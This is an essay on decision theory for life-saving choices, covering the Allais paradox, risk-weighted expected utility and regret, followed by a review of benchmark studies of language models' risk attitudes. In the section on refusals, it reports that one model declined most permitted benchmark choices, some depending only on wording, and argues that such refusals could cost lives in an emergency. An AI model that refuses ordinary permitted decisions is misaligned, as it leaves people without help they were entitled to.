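Every Allais chooser faces a similar conflict in the ticket problem, because they prefer a plan at the start that they would abandon after learning more about the ticket. Suppose an official learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, and then chooses between saving 100 people for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of saving 200. If the official now prefers the sure option, they would abandon plan 4. If they prefer the gamble, they would abandon plan 1.

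A chooser who expects to switch back can avoid the two wasted lives by keeping the safe plan. But this leaves them with a 25 percent chance of saving 300 people, although they would prefer a 20 percent chance of saving 400. They might even lock in the riskier plan by accepting a delay that results in one more death, when they could simply follow that plan without the delay. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard version of the argument but maintains that other versions still work. He defends the axiom in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

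A resolute chooser instead adopts the riskier plan and keeps to it after the weather clears. This avoids the loss and achieves what the chooser wanted at the start. But when the final choice comes, the chooser can still switch back and save 298 people for certain, which their current preferences favour. If they gamble anyway, they act against those preferences. If the plan has changed their preferences, they no longer have the Allais preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. A defender can reply that preferences about whole plans matter more than preferences at a single step. This reply is somewhat convincing for an official whose rescue policy was agreed in advance, but less so for someone who faces the final choice without an earlier plan.

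*On expected utility, part 2* gives a step-by-step argument that also supports accepting a small chance of saving many lives. Suppose someone prefers a coin flip that saves five people to saving one for certain, and would also swap five certain rescues for a coin flip that saves 15. The independence axiom then requires them to prefer a 25 percent chance of saving 15 to saving one for certain. If they accept a coin flip for three times as many lives at every later step, they soon prefer a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people to saving one for certain. Some readers will accept that conclusion, while others will take it as a reason to doubt the axiom.

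### Risk-weighted expected utility

In Buchak's alternative, a chooser must settle three things: how much each outcome is worth, how likely each one is, and how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Under expected utility theory, the chooser decides the first two, but only one answer to the third is rational. Buchak thinks people can rationally differ in their attitudes to risk, just as they can in their goals.

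To calculate the risk-weighted value of an option:

1. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, and start with the utility of the worst.
2. For each step up, find the gain in utility and the probability p of doing at least that well.
3. Multiply the gain by r(p), the weight that the chooser gives to that probability, and add the result.

For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, this gives

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

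where the sum runs from the second outcome to the best, and pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The function r never decreases, and it equals 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious chooser has r(p) = p², so a 50 percent chance counts for only 25 percent. Such a chooser who values every life equally would treat a coin flip for 100 lives as no better than 25 certain rescues.

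In the ticket problem, with utility equal to the number of lives saved, this chooser's values are:

| Plan | Calculation | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 for certain | 100 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 | 99.01 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 100 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 200 | 2.00 |

The chooser takes plans 1 and 4, which is the Allais pattern, while counting every life equally. The importance of ticket 1 varies, because raising the chance of saving at least 100 people from 99 to 100 percent adds 1.99 to an option's value, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.21. The pattern appears only when the larger rescue would save more than 121 people and fewer than 299. If it would save 300, even this chooser would prefer plan 2 to the guarantee.

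The same function avoids the absurdity in Rabin's theorem. The chooser refuses an even chance of 100 fewer or 110 more survivors, but accepts an even chance of 1,000 fewer or X more whenever X is above 3,000. They also take the gamble in Yudkowsky's example, since 0.9² × 500 = 405, which is just above 400. A chooser who counts lives equally prefers the 400 certain rescues only if r(0.9) is below 0.8, as it is when r(p) = p³.

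Squaring probabilities can't produce the common-ratio version of the pattern, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both weights by 16. An 80 percent chance gets 0.64 times the weight of certainty, and a 20 percent chance gets 0.64 times the weight of a 25 percent chance. The chooser therefore ranks the safer and riskier options the same way in both pairs. A milder function, the average of p and p², behaves differently:

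| Option | r(p) = p² | r(p) = (p + p²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 300 saved for certain | 300 | 300 |
| B: 80% chance of 400 | 256 | 288 |
| C: 25% chance of 300 | 18.75 | 46.9 |
| D: 20% chance of 400 | 16 | 48 |

With the squared function, the chooser takes A and C, which is consistent with independence, while with the average they take A and D, the Allais pattern. But the average doesn't produce the pattern in the ticket problem, because it makes plan 2 worth about 104, which is better than the guarantee. Neither function yields both patterns with these numbers, so a test could contradict the predictions of Buchak's theory.

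### Unwelcome information and unrelated rescues

Risk-weighted choosers still face the problem of abandoned plans. Suppose the chooser with r(p) = p² prefers plan 1 and can find out for free whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, a 10-in-11 chance of saving 200 is worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165, so the chooser will gamble rather than save 100 for certain. If it isn't, 100 people live either way. With the information, the chooser therefore ends up with plan 2, which they currently value at 99.01, compared with 100 for plan 1, so they would rather not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists refusing free information among the main objections to theories that reject independence. This seems especially worrying in an emergency, where it could mean declining a free forecast or test result.

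Another difficulty is that uncertainty about an unrelated rescue can change the chooser's decision. Suppose a coin flip elsewhere will decide whether another 1,000 people live. If the chooser applies r(p) = p² to the total number saved in both places, plan 1 is worth 350 and plan 2 about 354. The chooser now takes the gamble, although nothing about the local rescue has changed. If the chooser leaves the other rescue out of the calculation, they prefer the certain rescue again, but they then need a reason for leaving it out.

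Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have made similar criticisms of the theory's treatment of the Allais preferences. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers them and James Joyce, whose criticism concerns bets that guarantee a loss. The problem doesn't arise for someone who values each life equally and maximises expected utility, because the same 1,000 possible survivors add the same amount to both plans.

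### Is failure worse after refusing a certain rescue?

The Allais pattern may be defensible without giving up expected utility. If nobody survives, a decision-maker who chose plan 2 has let people die after refusing a certain rescue, while one who chose plan 4 had no certain rescue to refuse. Philosophers including John Broome have asked when such outcomes should count as different. If these two outcomes do differ, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

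Suppose failure after refusing a certain rescue is worse than ordinary failure by the equivalent of 1,000 lives. Plan 2 is then worth 109 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 99, less than plan 1, while plan 4 keeps its value of 20 and still beats plan 3. Someone who values the plans this way can also follow their original plan when the ticket problem unfolds in stages and a certain rescue becomes available later, because they count the penalty for failing after refusing it from the start. With the other 89 tickets saving nobody, the riskier plan is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and the safe one 11, so they plan the safe rescue and carry it out.

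The difficulty is that the penalty must exceed 900 lives in this example. Losing the 100 people who could have been saved for certain would have to be as bad as losing more than 1,000 in an ordinary failure. The penalty must exceed 500 lives in Yudkowsky's example and 100 in the choice between A and B. If regret means the decision-maker's own distress, it can hardly justify so large a penalty, since other people would die to spare the decision-maker a bad feeling. A better candidate is the victims' complaint that someone had a guaranteed way to save them and declined it. But the extra people whom only the gamble could have saved would also have a complaint against the cautious choice, and a later section discusses the questions of fairness this raises.

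It also matters which alternative the decision-maker looks back on. Koch and colleagues discuss a formula for regret that compares the result with what the other option would have produced. Applied to lives, it values an outcome at

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

where y is the number saved, z is the number the other option would have saved, and λ sets the strength of regret. With λ = 0.02 and separate draws for each option, the formula produces the Allais pattern in the choices between A and B and between C and D. In the ticket problem it can't, because one ticket settles both options. Ticket 1 means losing 100 people whom the other plan would have saved, whether the chooser took plan 2 or plan 4. To defend the pattern there, the chooser has to care specifically about having refused a guarantee.

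Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson (2017) allow for this concern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their theory assigns value to what would have happened as well as to what did happen. A chooser can therefore prefer failing when no option guaranteed success to failing when one did. In related work, they let the chances themselves have value, so someone can dislike risk as such and still maximise expected value in this wider sense.

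Critics worry that this freedom makes the theory trivial. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, any set of choices can be described as consistent, even a framing reversal. Broome responds that outcomes should be separated only when it is rational to care about the difference. This avoids triviality, but the argument about certainty then becomes an ethical one about whether refusing a guarantee makes the deaths worse. Fixing the penalty in advance also helps, because it leads to definite predictions. With a penalty of 1,000 lives, the chooser would have to take plan 2 if its larger rescue saved 300 people instead of 200.

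Broome also raised a more technical problem, which is that the standard theory requires preferences over every combination of events and outcomes, including impossible ones. The chooser would have to rank a version of plan 4 in which people die after a certain rescue is refused, even though no certain rescue was on offer.

Caring about what might have been can also lead people to choose options that save fewer lives. Koch and colleagues discuss Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil's example of a Russian roulette player who chooses between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. If the player gives only half as much credit for surviving thanks to the safer gun, the formula ranks the more dangerous gun higher. Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights can make sense elsewhere, such as when a judge thinks it worse to cause harm by imposing bail than to fail to prevent it. They prove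 that such preferences are coherent if outcomes include what would have happened under the alternatives, but this doesn't make the rule a good one for rescues. The same preferences can violate the usual axioms when judged by actual results alone.

### A model that prefers certainty

Researchers have so far given models Allais problems only about money. Suppose, though, that a model reliably chose plans 1 and 4 in the ticket problem. If each life counts equally and expected utility is correct, its mistake is choosing plan 1, which gives up 9 expected lives. Developers should then not correct the model the way Savage corrected himself, because it would become consistent but save even fewer people on average.

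On Buchak's view, the pattern may be rational if one function r also fits the model's other choices. Someone could test this by estimating r from simple gambles and using it to predict the model's choice in the ticket problem. A good fit would show only that the model's caution is coherent. Buchak defends people's freedom to pursue their own aims as they see fit, but a model that recommends a rescue plan takes risks with other people's lives. A good fit would not settle whose attitude to risk the model should follow, or whether a cautious rule remains sensible when many copies of the model apply it.

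Defending the preference on the grounds that it avoids refusing a guarantee would need different evidence. The model's preference for the safer rescue should weaken once its chance of success falls from 100 percent to 99, because there is no longer a guarantee to refuse. The model should also give the refusal the same weight in similar cases. A written explanation that mentions regret isn't enough, since regret may not be why the model made the choice.

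None of these defences applies to a model whose answers vary at random. Noise can produce the same pattern, as Chambers and Echenique (2026) also note in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, but it doesn't justify the choices. Under both expected utility and Buchak's theory, each option has one value, so a chooser should answer the same question the same way unless the options are tied. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't help either, because two runs of the same prompt involve the same people, chances and refused guarantee.

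Random variation also makes a model's choices worse by its own standards. The noisy risk-neutral chooser in the earlier example picked A over B in 27 percent of runs. Each time, it gave up 20 expected lives for certainty, which has no value in itself under risk neutrality. The average loss was 5.4 expected lives per decision.

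## How close are current models to risk neutrality?

Several current models are almost risk-neutral in choices involving small sums at even odds. Others give up a large part of the expected value for certainty, and some of the nearly neutral models become cautious when millions of dollars are at stake. The fullest evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities that tested nine models on gambles over tokens, money and other goods. None of the gambles concerned how many people survive. The closest was a medical scenario with outcomes in years of life, and the other results apply to choices about lives only by analogy.

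### The ladder of sure amounts

In the basic test, a model chooses between a gamble with a 50 percent chance of winning 20 tokens, and nothing otherwise, and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. The tokens have no use outside the game. There are eleven sure amounts, and the model normally sees only one at a time, so it can't compare offers.

Mikaelson and colleagues repeat each rung 50 times and fit a curve to the share of answers that take the sure amount x:

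P(sure option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

The certainty equivalent is −a/b, the amount at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If a model always gambles when the alternative is 7 tokens and always accepts 8, the curve crosses 50 percent at 7.5 tokens. The risk premium is then 2.5 tokens, or 25 percent of the gamble's expected value.

On this ladder, a risk-neutral model can easily score 9.5 instead of 10. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens, but at 10 the options tie in expected value. If it takes the sure amount there, the curve crosses halfway between the two rungs. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found that eight of nine models usually broke ties this way in money gambles, taking the sure option on 62 to 89 percent of ties. A score of 9.5 could also come from caution worth less than one token, which the ladder is too coarse to detect.

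### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. If these models treated people as they treat tokens, GPT-4.1 would choose saving 8 people for certain over an even chance of saving 20, while GPT-5.6 would do so only if the certain option saved at least 10.

The smaller versions approached risk neutrality less directly. The "mini" line rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1, and the "nano" line fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

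Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, studied earlier models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. They told the models to maximise their points over 90 rounds of even-odds gambles. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. But the fitted measure of risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra points lose value, did not change significantly. Instead, the newer models gave less weight to losses and chose less erratically.

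Models from several companies come close to risk neutrality, and they do so on more than one set of prompts. Marks and Vollberg gave models even-odds gambles over gains and losses of up to £12. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 gambled at least 94 percent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and at most 10 percent of the time when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 84 and 11 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick barely responded to expected value, at 32 and 23 percent.

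The gambles also tested loss aversion. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, but the nine models' estimated weights ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. A model with weak loss aversion could still show framing reversals, in which its choice changes when only the wording does.

### Which models give steady answers?

A certainty equivalent is useful for predicting a model's choices only if it stays roughly the same when irrelevant details change. Mikaelson and colleagues changed the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw the sure amounts together or separately. They also rewrote the basic prompt in 37 ways, including in archaic English, and tested 31 added sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday" and a warning that a financial adviser would review the answer.

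The first column below gives the standard deviation, in tokens, when the prompt stayed the same. The other columns give the largest difference between certainty equivalents when one feature changed.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order of options | Sure amounts together or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
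| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. Its certainty equivalent could shift by almost 15 percent of the gamble's expected value depending on whether it saw the amounts together or separately. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models", but all these figures measure spread, so larger numbers mean less stability.

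Even perfect steadiness on one gamble doesn't guarantee the same attitude on another. That requires changing the gamble itself.

### Larger gambles, larger premiums

A separate set of tests gave models dollar gambles with no story or beneficiary. The table shows the published results for two of these gambles, converted to risk premiums as a percentage of expected value. A 5 percent premium probably just reflects tie-breaking, since GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first possible rung on every ladder.

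| Model | $8 or nothing | $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31% | 68% |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, would thus accept about $65 for certain instead of a 50% chance of $400. A recent model isn't necessarily risk-neutral, even on problems that contain only numbers.

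Another experiment used much larger stakes, with gambles whose expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. The two possible outcomes were always 50 percent and 150 percent of the expected value, so the largest risk premium a model could show was 50 percent.

- GPT-5.6 was neutral at $10 and had a premium of about 8 percent at $10 million.
- Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5 percent to about 15 percent.
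- Sonnet 5 went from 10 percent to 24 percent.
- Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 percent of neutrality throughout.

The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the models could be risk neutral here without doing any arithmetic. This may explain why Llama looked much more neutral than in the table above. Qwen3-8B changed even more. In the dollar gambles without a story, when the gamble offered either a prize or nothing, it took the sure amount even at the lowest rung.

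The diminishing value of money could explain much of this growing caution. A person with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and about 13 percent of the $10 million one. Most of the models' premiums for the largest gambles are about this size. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the human pattern from training data, or that later training makes them more careful when more is at stake. Neither explanation shows whether a model would become more cautious as a rescue grew from ten people to ten million.

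### Choosing for a person, for itself or for another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues also changed who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI system, they asked the model to decide by estimating that recipient's preferences. These are the certainty equivalents for the gamble on 20 tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
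| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the expected value when choosing for a person. GLM-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also most cautious when choosing for people, though Gemini's shift was only 0.39 tokens. The recipient made no meaningful difference to the choices of GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3-8B.

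The models were instructed to estimate preferences, and most people are cautious about gambles, so a model that predicts people's choices well should score below 10 when it decides for them, whatever its own default. GPT-5.6 may have scored identically because it estimated that people are risk-neutral, but more likely it calculated the expected value and ignored the recipient. Whether a model should be more careful with other people's outcomes is a separate, ethical question.

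Giving the tokens a use generally made the models more cautious. When each token meant $10 for the person, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by a further 0.67, DeepSeek's by 0.35 and Sonnet's by 0.25. Opus 5, which was already cautious when choosing for people, hardly changed, and Kimi K3 shifted slightly back towards the gamble. Some models also became more cautious when tokens would buy computer processors for an AI, or would determine how strongly its later answers were steered towards being helpful. None of these consequences changed GPT-5.6's choices.

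### Realistic decisions

Thirteen scenarios used practical decisions instead of tokens, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of the scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, meaning it gave up more than 20 percent of the expected value.

Opus 5's most extreme result concerned its own autonomy. It chose a guarantee of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake and that human oversight catches its errors. The choice counts as extreme risk aversion on the ladder, but it may have little to do with risk, because a chooser who sees no benefit in more autonomy loses nothing by refusing the gamble.

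GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one scenario, about a teachers' pension fund. They chose between an investment with a fixed annual return for ten years and a risky one that would return either 12 percent every year or 2 percent every year. In some runs, both models accepted a fixed return of 5 or 5.5 percent, although the risky investment's average return was 7 percent. They gave up more than that average suggests because, with compounding, the risky investment's average final value matches a fixed return of about 8 percent a year. One of Gemini's explanations was that a shortfall would harm retirees more than a surplus would help them. That is a reason based on the value of money to retirees, not on a dislike of uncertainty itself.

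### Years of life

The medical scenario casts the model as a "medical researcher & policymaker" who must recommend one of two drugs for an invented neurological disease. Patients on Veltrixan "live for an additional 8.5 years on average after diagnosis". On Azoprene, the disease regresses in half of patients, who live 15 more years on average, and accelerates in the other half, who live 2 more. Nobody can predict which patients will benefit. Mikaelson and colleagues built the ladder by varying the 8.5-year figure.

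The outcomes are therefore years of life, not numbers of lives saved. A policymaker also faces little risk in the total, because 10,000 patients would gain about 85,000 years on either drug. The drugs differ in how those years are distributed. Azoprene leaves half the patients with 2 years, while Veltrixan is described only by its average. If a model chose Veltrixan even when it offered fewer than 8.5 years, the choice might reflect risk aversion on each patient's behalf or an aversion to such unequal results.

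Mikaelson and colleagues chart the models' answers to this scenario but give no separate figure for each. Their written results support the following:

| Model | Medical scenario |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | No clear shift from the same gamble without a story |
| Llama 4 Maverick | More willing to gamble than without a story, as in every scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | No individual result stated |
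| Qwen3-8B | No usable story-free result for comparison |

The results without a story imply that the first four models would treat roughly 8 certain years as equivalent to a gamble averaging 8.5 years. The risk of patients dying early seems to have had little effect on these models' choices, at least at even odds.

### A stated disaster produces firm caution

Models sometimes showed very consistent caution. In one group of scenarios, the gamble's worse result was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In another, the same low figure would also trigger a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank.

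Models could be cautious in scenarios with or without a threshold, but their choices were stable across prompt wordings only when there was one. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed the wording, the certainty equivalent moved by 15 to 24 percent of the ladder's range in three scenarios without a threshold, but by only 1 to 6 percent in three matched scenarios with one. In some of the scenarios without a threshold, such as a decision about farming policy, most of the movement came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question.

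One tentative explanation is that a threshold gives the model a clear rule, never to risk falling below it, whereas without a threshold the model has to decide each time whether the task calls for the highest average outcome or for caution.

A threshold can also give the cautious choice the higher expected value. Suppose a field hospital can treat 60 patients for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of treating 100 or 30. The gamble averages 65. But if the hospital must close when it treats fewer than 40, and 20 later patients would then die untreated, the worse result is a net 10 and the average falls to 55. A model that refuses the gamble may therefore be accounting for later deaths that a comparison of 60 with 65 leaves out. The refusal would be harder to defend if the closure led to only one more death, so a test of thresholds about lives should vary how many people die when the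 threshold is crossed.

### Calculating the average and acting on it

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models became steadier because they more often calculate the expected values and choose the larger one. The wording of a question may change a model's general impression of the options, but it doesn't change the result of the calculation. Earlier OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they saw the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

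The researchers compared older and newer models from seven families. Two other AI models classified the explanations for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. These two were not shown which model had written each answer, and a third settled their disagreements.

Most of the older models calculated expected value before choosing against it. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of such cases. Arithmetic errors accounted for up to 11 percent of a model's departures in the GLM family and at most 5 percent elsewhere. More often, the models gave the story more weight than the numbers, particularly GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. When models did follow expected value, the newer ones were more likely to ignore the story altogether. In the GPT pair, the share of these choices that ignored the story rose from 35 percent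 in the older model to 93 percent in the newer one.

The claim that older models could already calculate expected value has the least support for OpenAI, where the move to risk neutrality is best documented. GPT-4o stated an expected value in 54 percent of its answers, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6, so calculating more often probably explains part of the move. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what produced its choice. GLM-5.2 is an exception to the trend toward neutrality, since it departed from expected value more than its predecessor did.

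Opus 5 treats the average outcome as one consideration among several. In the pension scenario, it correctly noted that the risky fund had the higher average but argued that a pension's fixed obligations mattered more.

Models that have no room to calculate are more cautious, though this may not be the only reason. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single letter, with no reasoning. They described each model's preferences with the formula

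value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) and β is the strength of risk aversion. A neutral model would have a β of zero, but all twelve had a positive one. At 0.004, the estimate for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, an investment whose standard deviation rose from 10 to 30 percent would need its expected return to rise from 10 to about 13.5 percent to remain equally attractive. Yet the prompt gave the expected returns, so a neutral model only had to pick the larger number. The financial setting may have encouraged caution, as it did for GPT-5.6 with the pension fund.

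### When a model refuses to choose

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis, whereas Opus 5 had answered all 17,750 of its questions. Opus 5.5 refused every time when the tokens were for itself, and 69 percent of the time when they were for a person and had no stated use. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70 percent of the questions about AI systems and 33 percent of those about human affairs.

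A refusal selects neither the sure option nor the gamble, though they describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals also suggest a reaction to wording. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt presented the gamble first and 1 percent of the time when it presented the sure option first, although the risks were identical. Some gambles with no story also produced refusals, up to a third of the time, and the safety filter returned no reason.

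If people in an emergency wait for a model's advice before acting, its refusal to choose could lead to more deaths than either plan. Refusing would then be the worst choice by expected value, and also by any cautious rule based on the number of survivors.

### Only even odds

Every gamble in the benchmark has a 50 percent chance of each result. Real decisions about lives often involve a small chance of disaster, such as a 1 percent risk that a vaccine campaign fails and 10,000 people die. People tend to treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones, and a model that is risk neutral about a coin flip might do the same.

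Using a single probability also makes it hard to separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on each outcome. When Opus 5 treats 7.98 tokens for a person as equal to an even chance of 20, it may be weighting the 50 percent chance at about 40 percent, or it may value each additional token less, with a utility of roughly x^0.75. Mikaelson and colleagues don't try to distinguish these explanations. They argue that near-neutral results are easier to interpret, because a model that maximises the expected amount of a good is probably neutral about risk if the good doesn't become more valuable as it accumulates.

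These results may not hold for the models released since the tests, because neighbouring versions have differed in the past. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 differed by 1.7 tokens on the basic gamble, and Opus 5 never refused, while Opus 5.5 refused most of the time on some tasks.

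## Do medical, military and emergency settings change the risks models accept?

Models often choose differently when the same odds appear in a different setting, but this doesn't always mean their attitude to risk has changed. The setting can change the stakes a model infers, how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake, or how readily it acts at all. The experiments below measure territory, money, hospital referrals or answers to moral dilemmas. None varies how many people live or die, so they bear on choices about lives only indirectly.

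### The same odds in different stories

Payne put the same choice into several stories. The model could take half a point for certain, a 50 percent chance of one point or a 25 percent chance of two points, all worth half a point on average. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a sports final, territory or control of a trade route. He wrote a gain and a loss version of each story and ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. The table combines their answers.

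| Story | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sports final | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Loss wording made the models bolder in the sports final and the armed disputes, barely mattered for trade and the merger, and made them more cautious about careers. The sports final had by far the largest framing effect, although Payne writes that military stories produced far larger effects than civilian ones. With the three options scored 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, loss wording raised the average choice by 1.67 in the final and by 0.43 in the border dispute. The models chose the riskiest military option, escalation, only once in more than 700 answers to the English-language crises,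 but they chose an all-out attack in 86 percent of answers when their sports team was losing.

The sports result may have little to do with framing, because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the score is level with two minutes left. The cautious option guarantees a half-point lead, which wins the game if it holds, while the boldest option takes the lead only a quarter of the time. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points and half a point is useless, which is the reason GPT-4o gave for rejecting the cautious option. None of the three options could close the gap, so the cautious option no longer had the advantage it had in the level game, but there was no numerical reason to prefer the other two either.

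The points in the military stories leave out deaths, which are more important. In one answer, o3 correctly calculated that all three options had the same expected territory, then argued against escalation because of "probable casualties" and the danger of a wider war. If an attack would kill hundreds of soldiers, options with the same expected territory differ in expected deaths, so a model could refuse to attack without disliking risk.

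The change in wording affected even models that calculated the averages. o3 calculated them correctly in about 85 percent of its answers to the military stories, but it still took more risk in the maritime crisis and the border dispute when outcomes were worded as losses. Overall, models that reasoned at length were no less sensitive to the wording than those that didn't.

In Payne's purely mathematical version, which removed the framing effects, GPT-4o and o3 answered that they were indifferent at least 98 percent of the time. When he required them to choose, they took the certain option in all 399 valid answers. These choices don't show that either model would give up expected value for certainty, although Payne interprets them as aversion to variance. o3's printed working starts from a value function that is linear in the points, which makes indifference the only correct answer, and describes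 the risk-free option as a natural tie-breaker.

### Judging the danger and deciding what to do

Two models may act differently because they judge the danger differently or because they respond differently to the same danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks, which were steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and choosing an investment strategy. In each task, participants rated the danger and then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold.

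For each model and task, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve E(x), the average action at each level x of stated danger from 0 to 1. They measured the model's risk attitude as the area under that curve:

attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The result ranges from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Suppose two models both rate a patient's danger at 0.6, but one assigns the second-highest level of urgency and the other assigns the third-highest. Their danger ratings are the same, so the difference between their decisions counts as a difference in risk attitude.

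Five models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. It was the least predictable in triage, where it made its most common decision only 66 percent of the time. The models' ranking by how sharply they responded to rising danger changed from task to task.

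These findings are compatible with Payne's, because all five models could be far more careful with patients than with drones and still rank in the same order. We can't tell from the scores whether this happened, since one step on a hospital's urgency scale has no fixed equivalent in drone flying.

The method also doesn't fully separate a model's beliefs from its attitude to risk. A cautious model might rate a patient's danger at 0.8 where another rates it at 0.6, and then make the same choice as the other model would at any given rating. The method would count the first model's caution as a belief about the patient.

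### When is it too cautious to send someone to hospital?

A triage system has to decide who needs emergency care, and it can fail by missing an emergency or by sending someone who didn't need to go. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, explain how the relative cost of these errors determines the right decision. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M the cost of a missed emergency and U the cost of an unnecessary visit. Keeping the patient at home has an average cost of p × M, and sending them costs (1 − p) × U. Sending them is better when

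p > U / (M + U)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for sending a patient to emergency care is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Suppose 100 patients each have a 12 percent chance of needing that care, and an unnecessary visit counts as one unit of harm. Keeping them all at home leads on average to 12 missed emergencies, or 120 units of harm, while sending them all leads to 88 unnecessary visits, or 88 units. Even a risk-neutral doctor would send all 100. If a missed emergency were only five times as bad, the threshold would be about 17 percent and the same doctor would send none of them.

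The same reasoning works when only deaths count. Suppose one missed emergency in 10 is fatal, and one unnecessary visit in 1,000 causes a death by delaying someone else's treatment. A missed emergency is then 100 times as bad, so the threshold is about 1 percent.

| 1,000 patients, each with this chance of an emergency | Expected deaths if all stay home | Expected deaths if all go |
|---|---|---|
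| 3% | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.995 |

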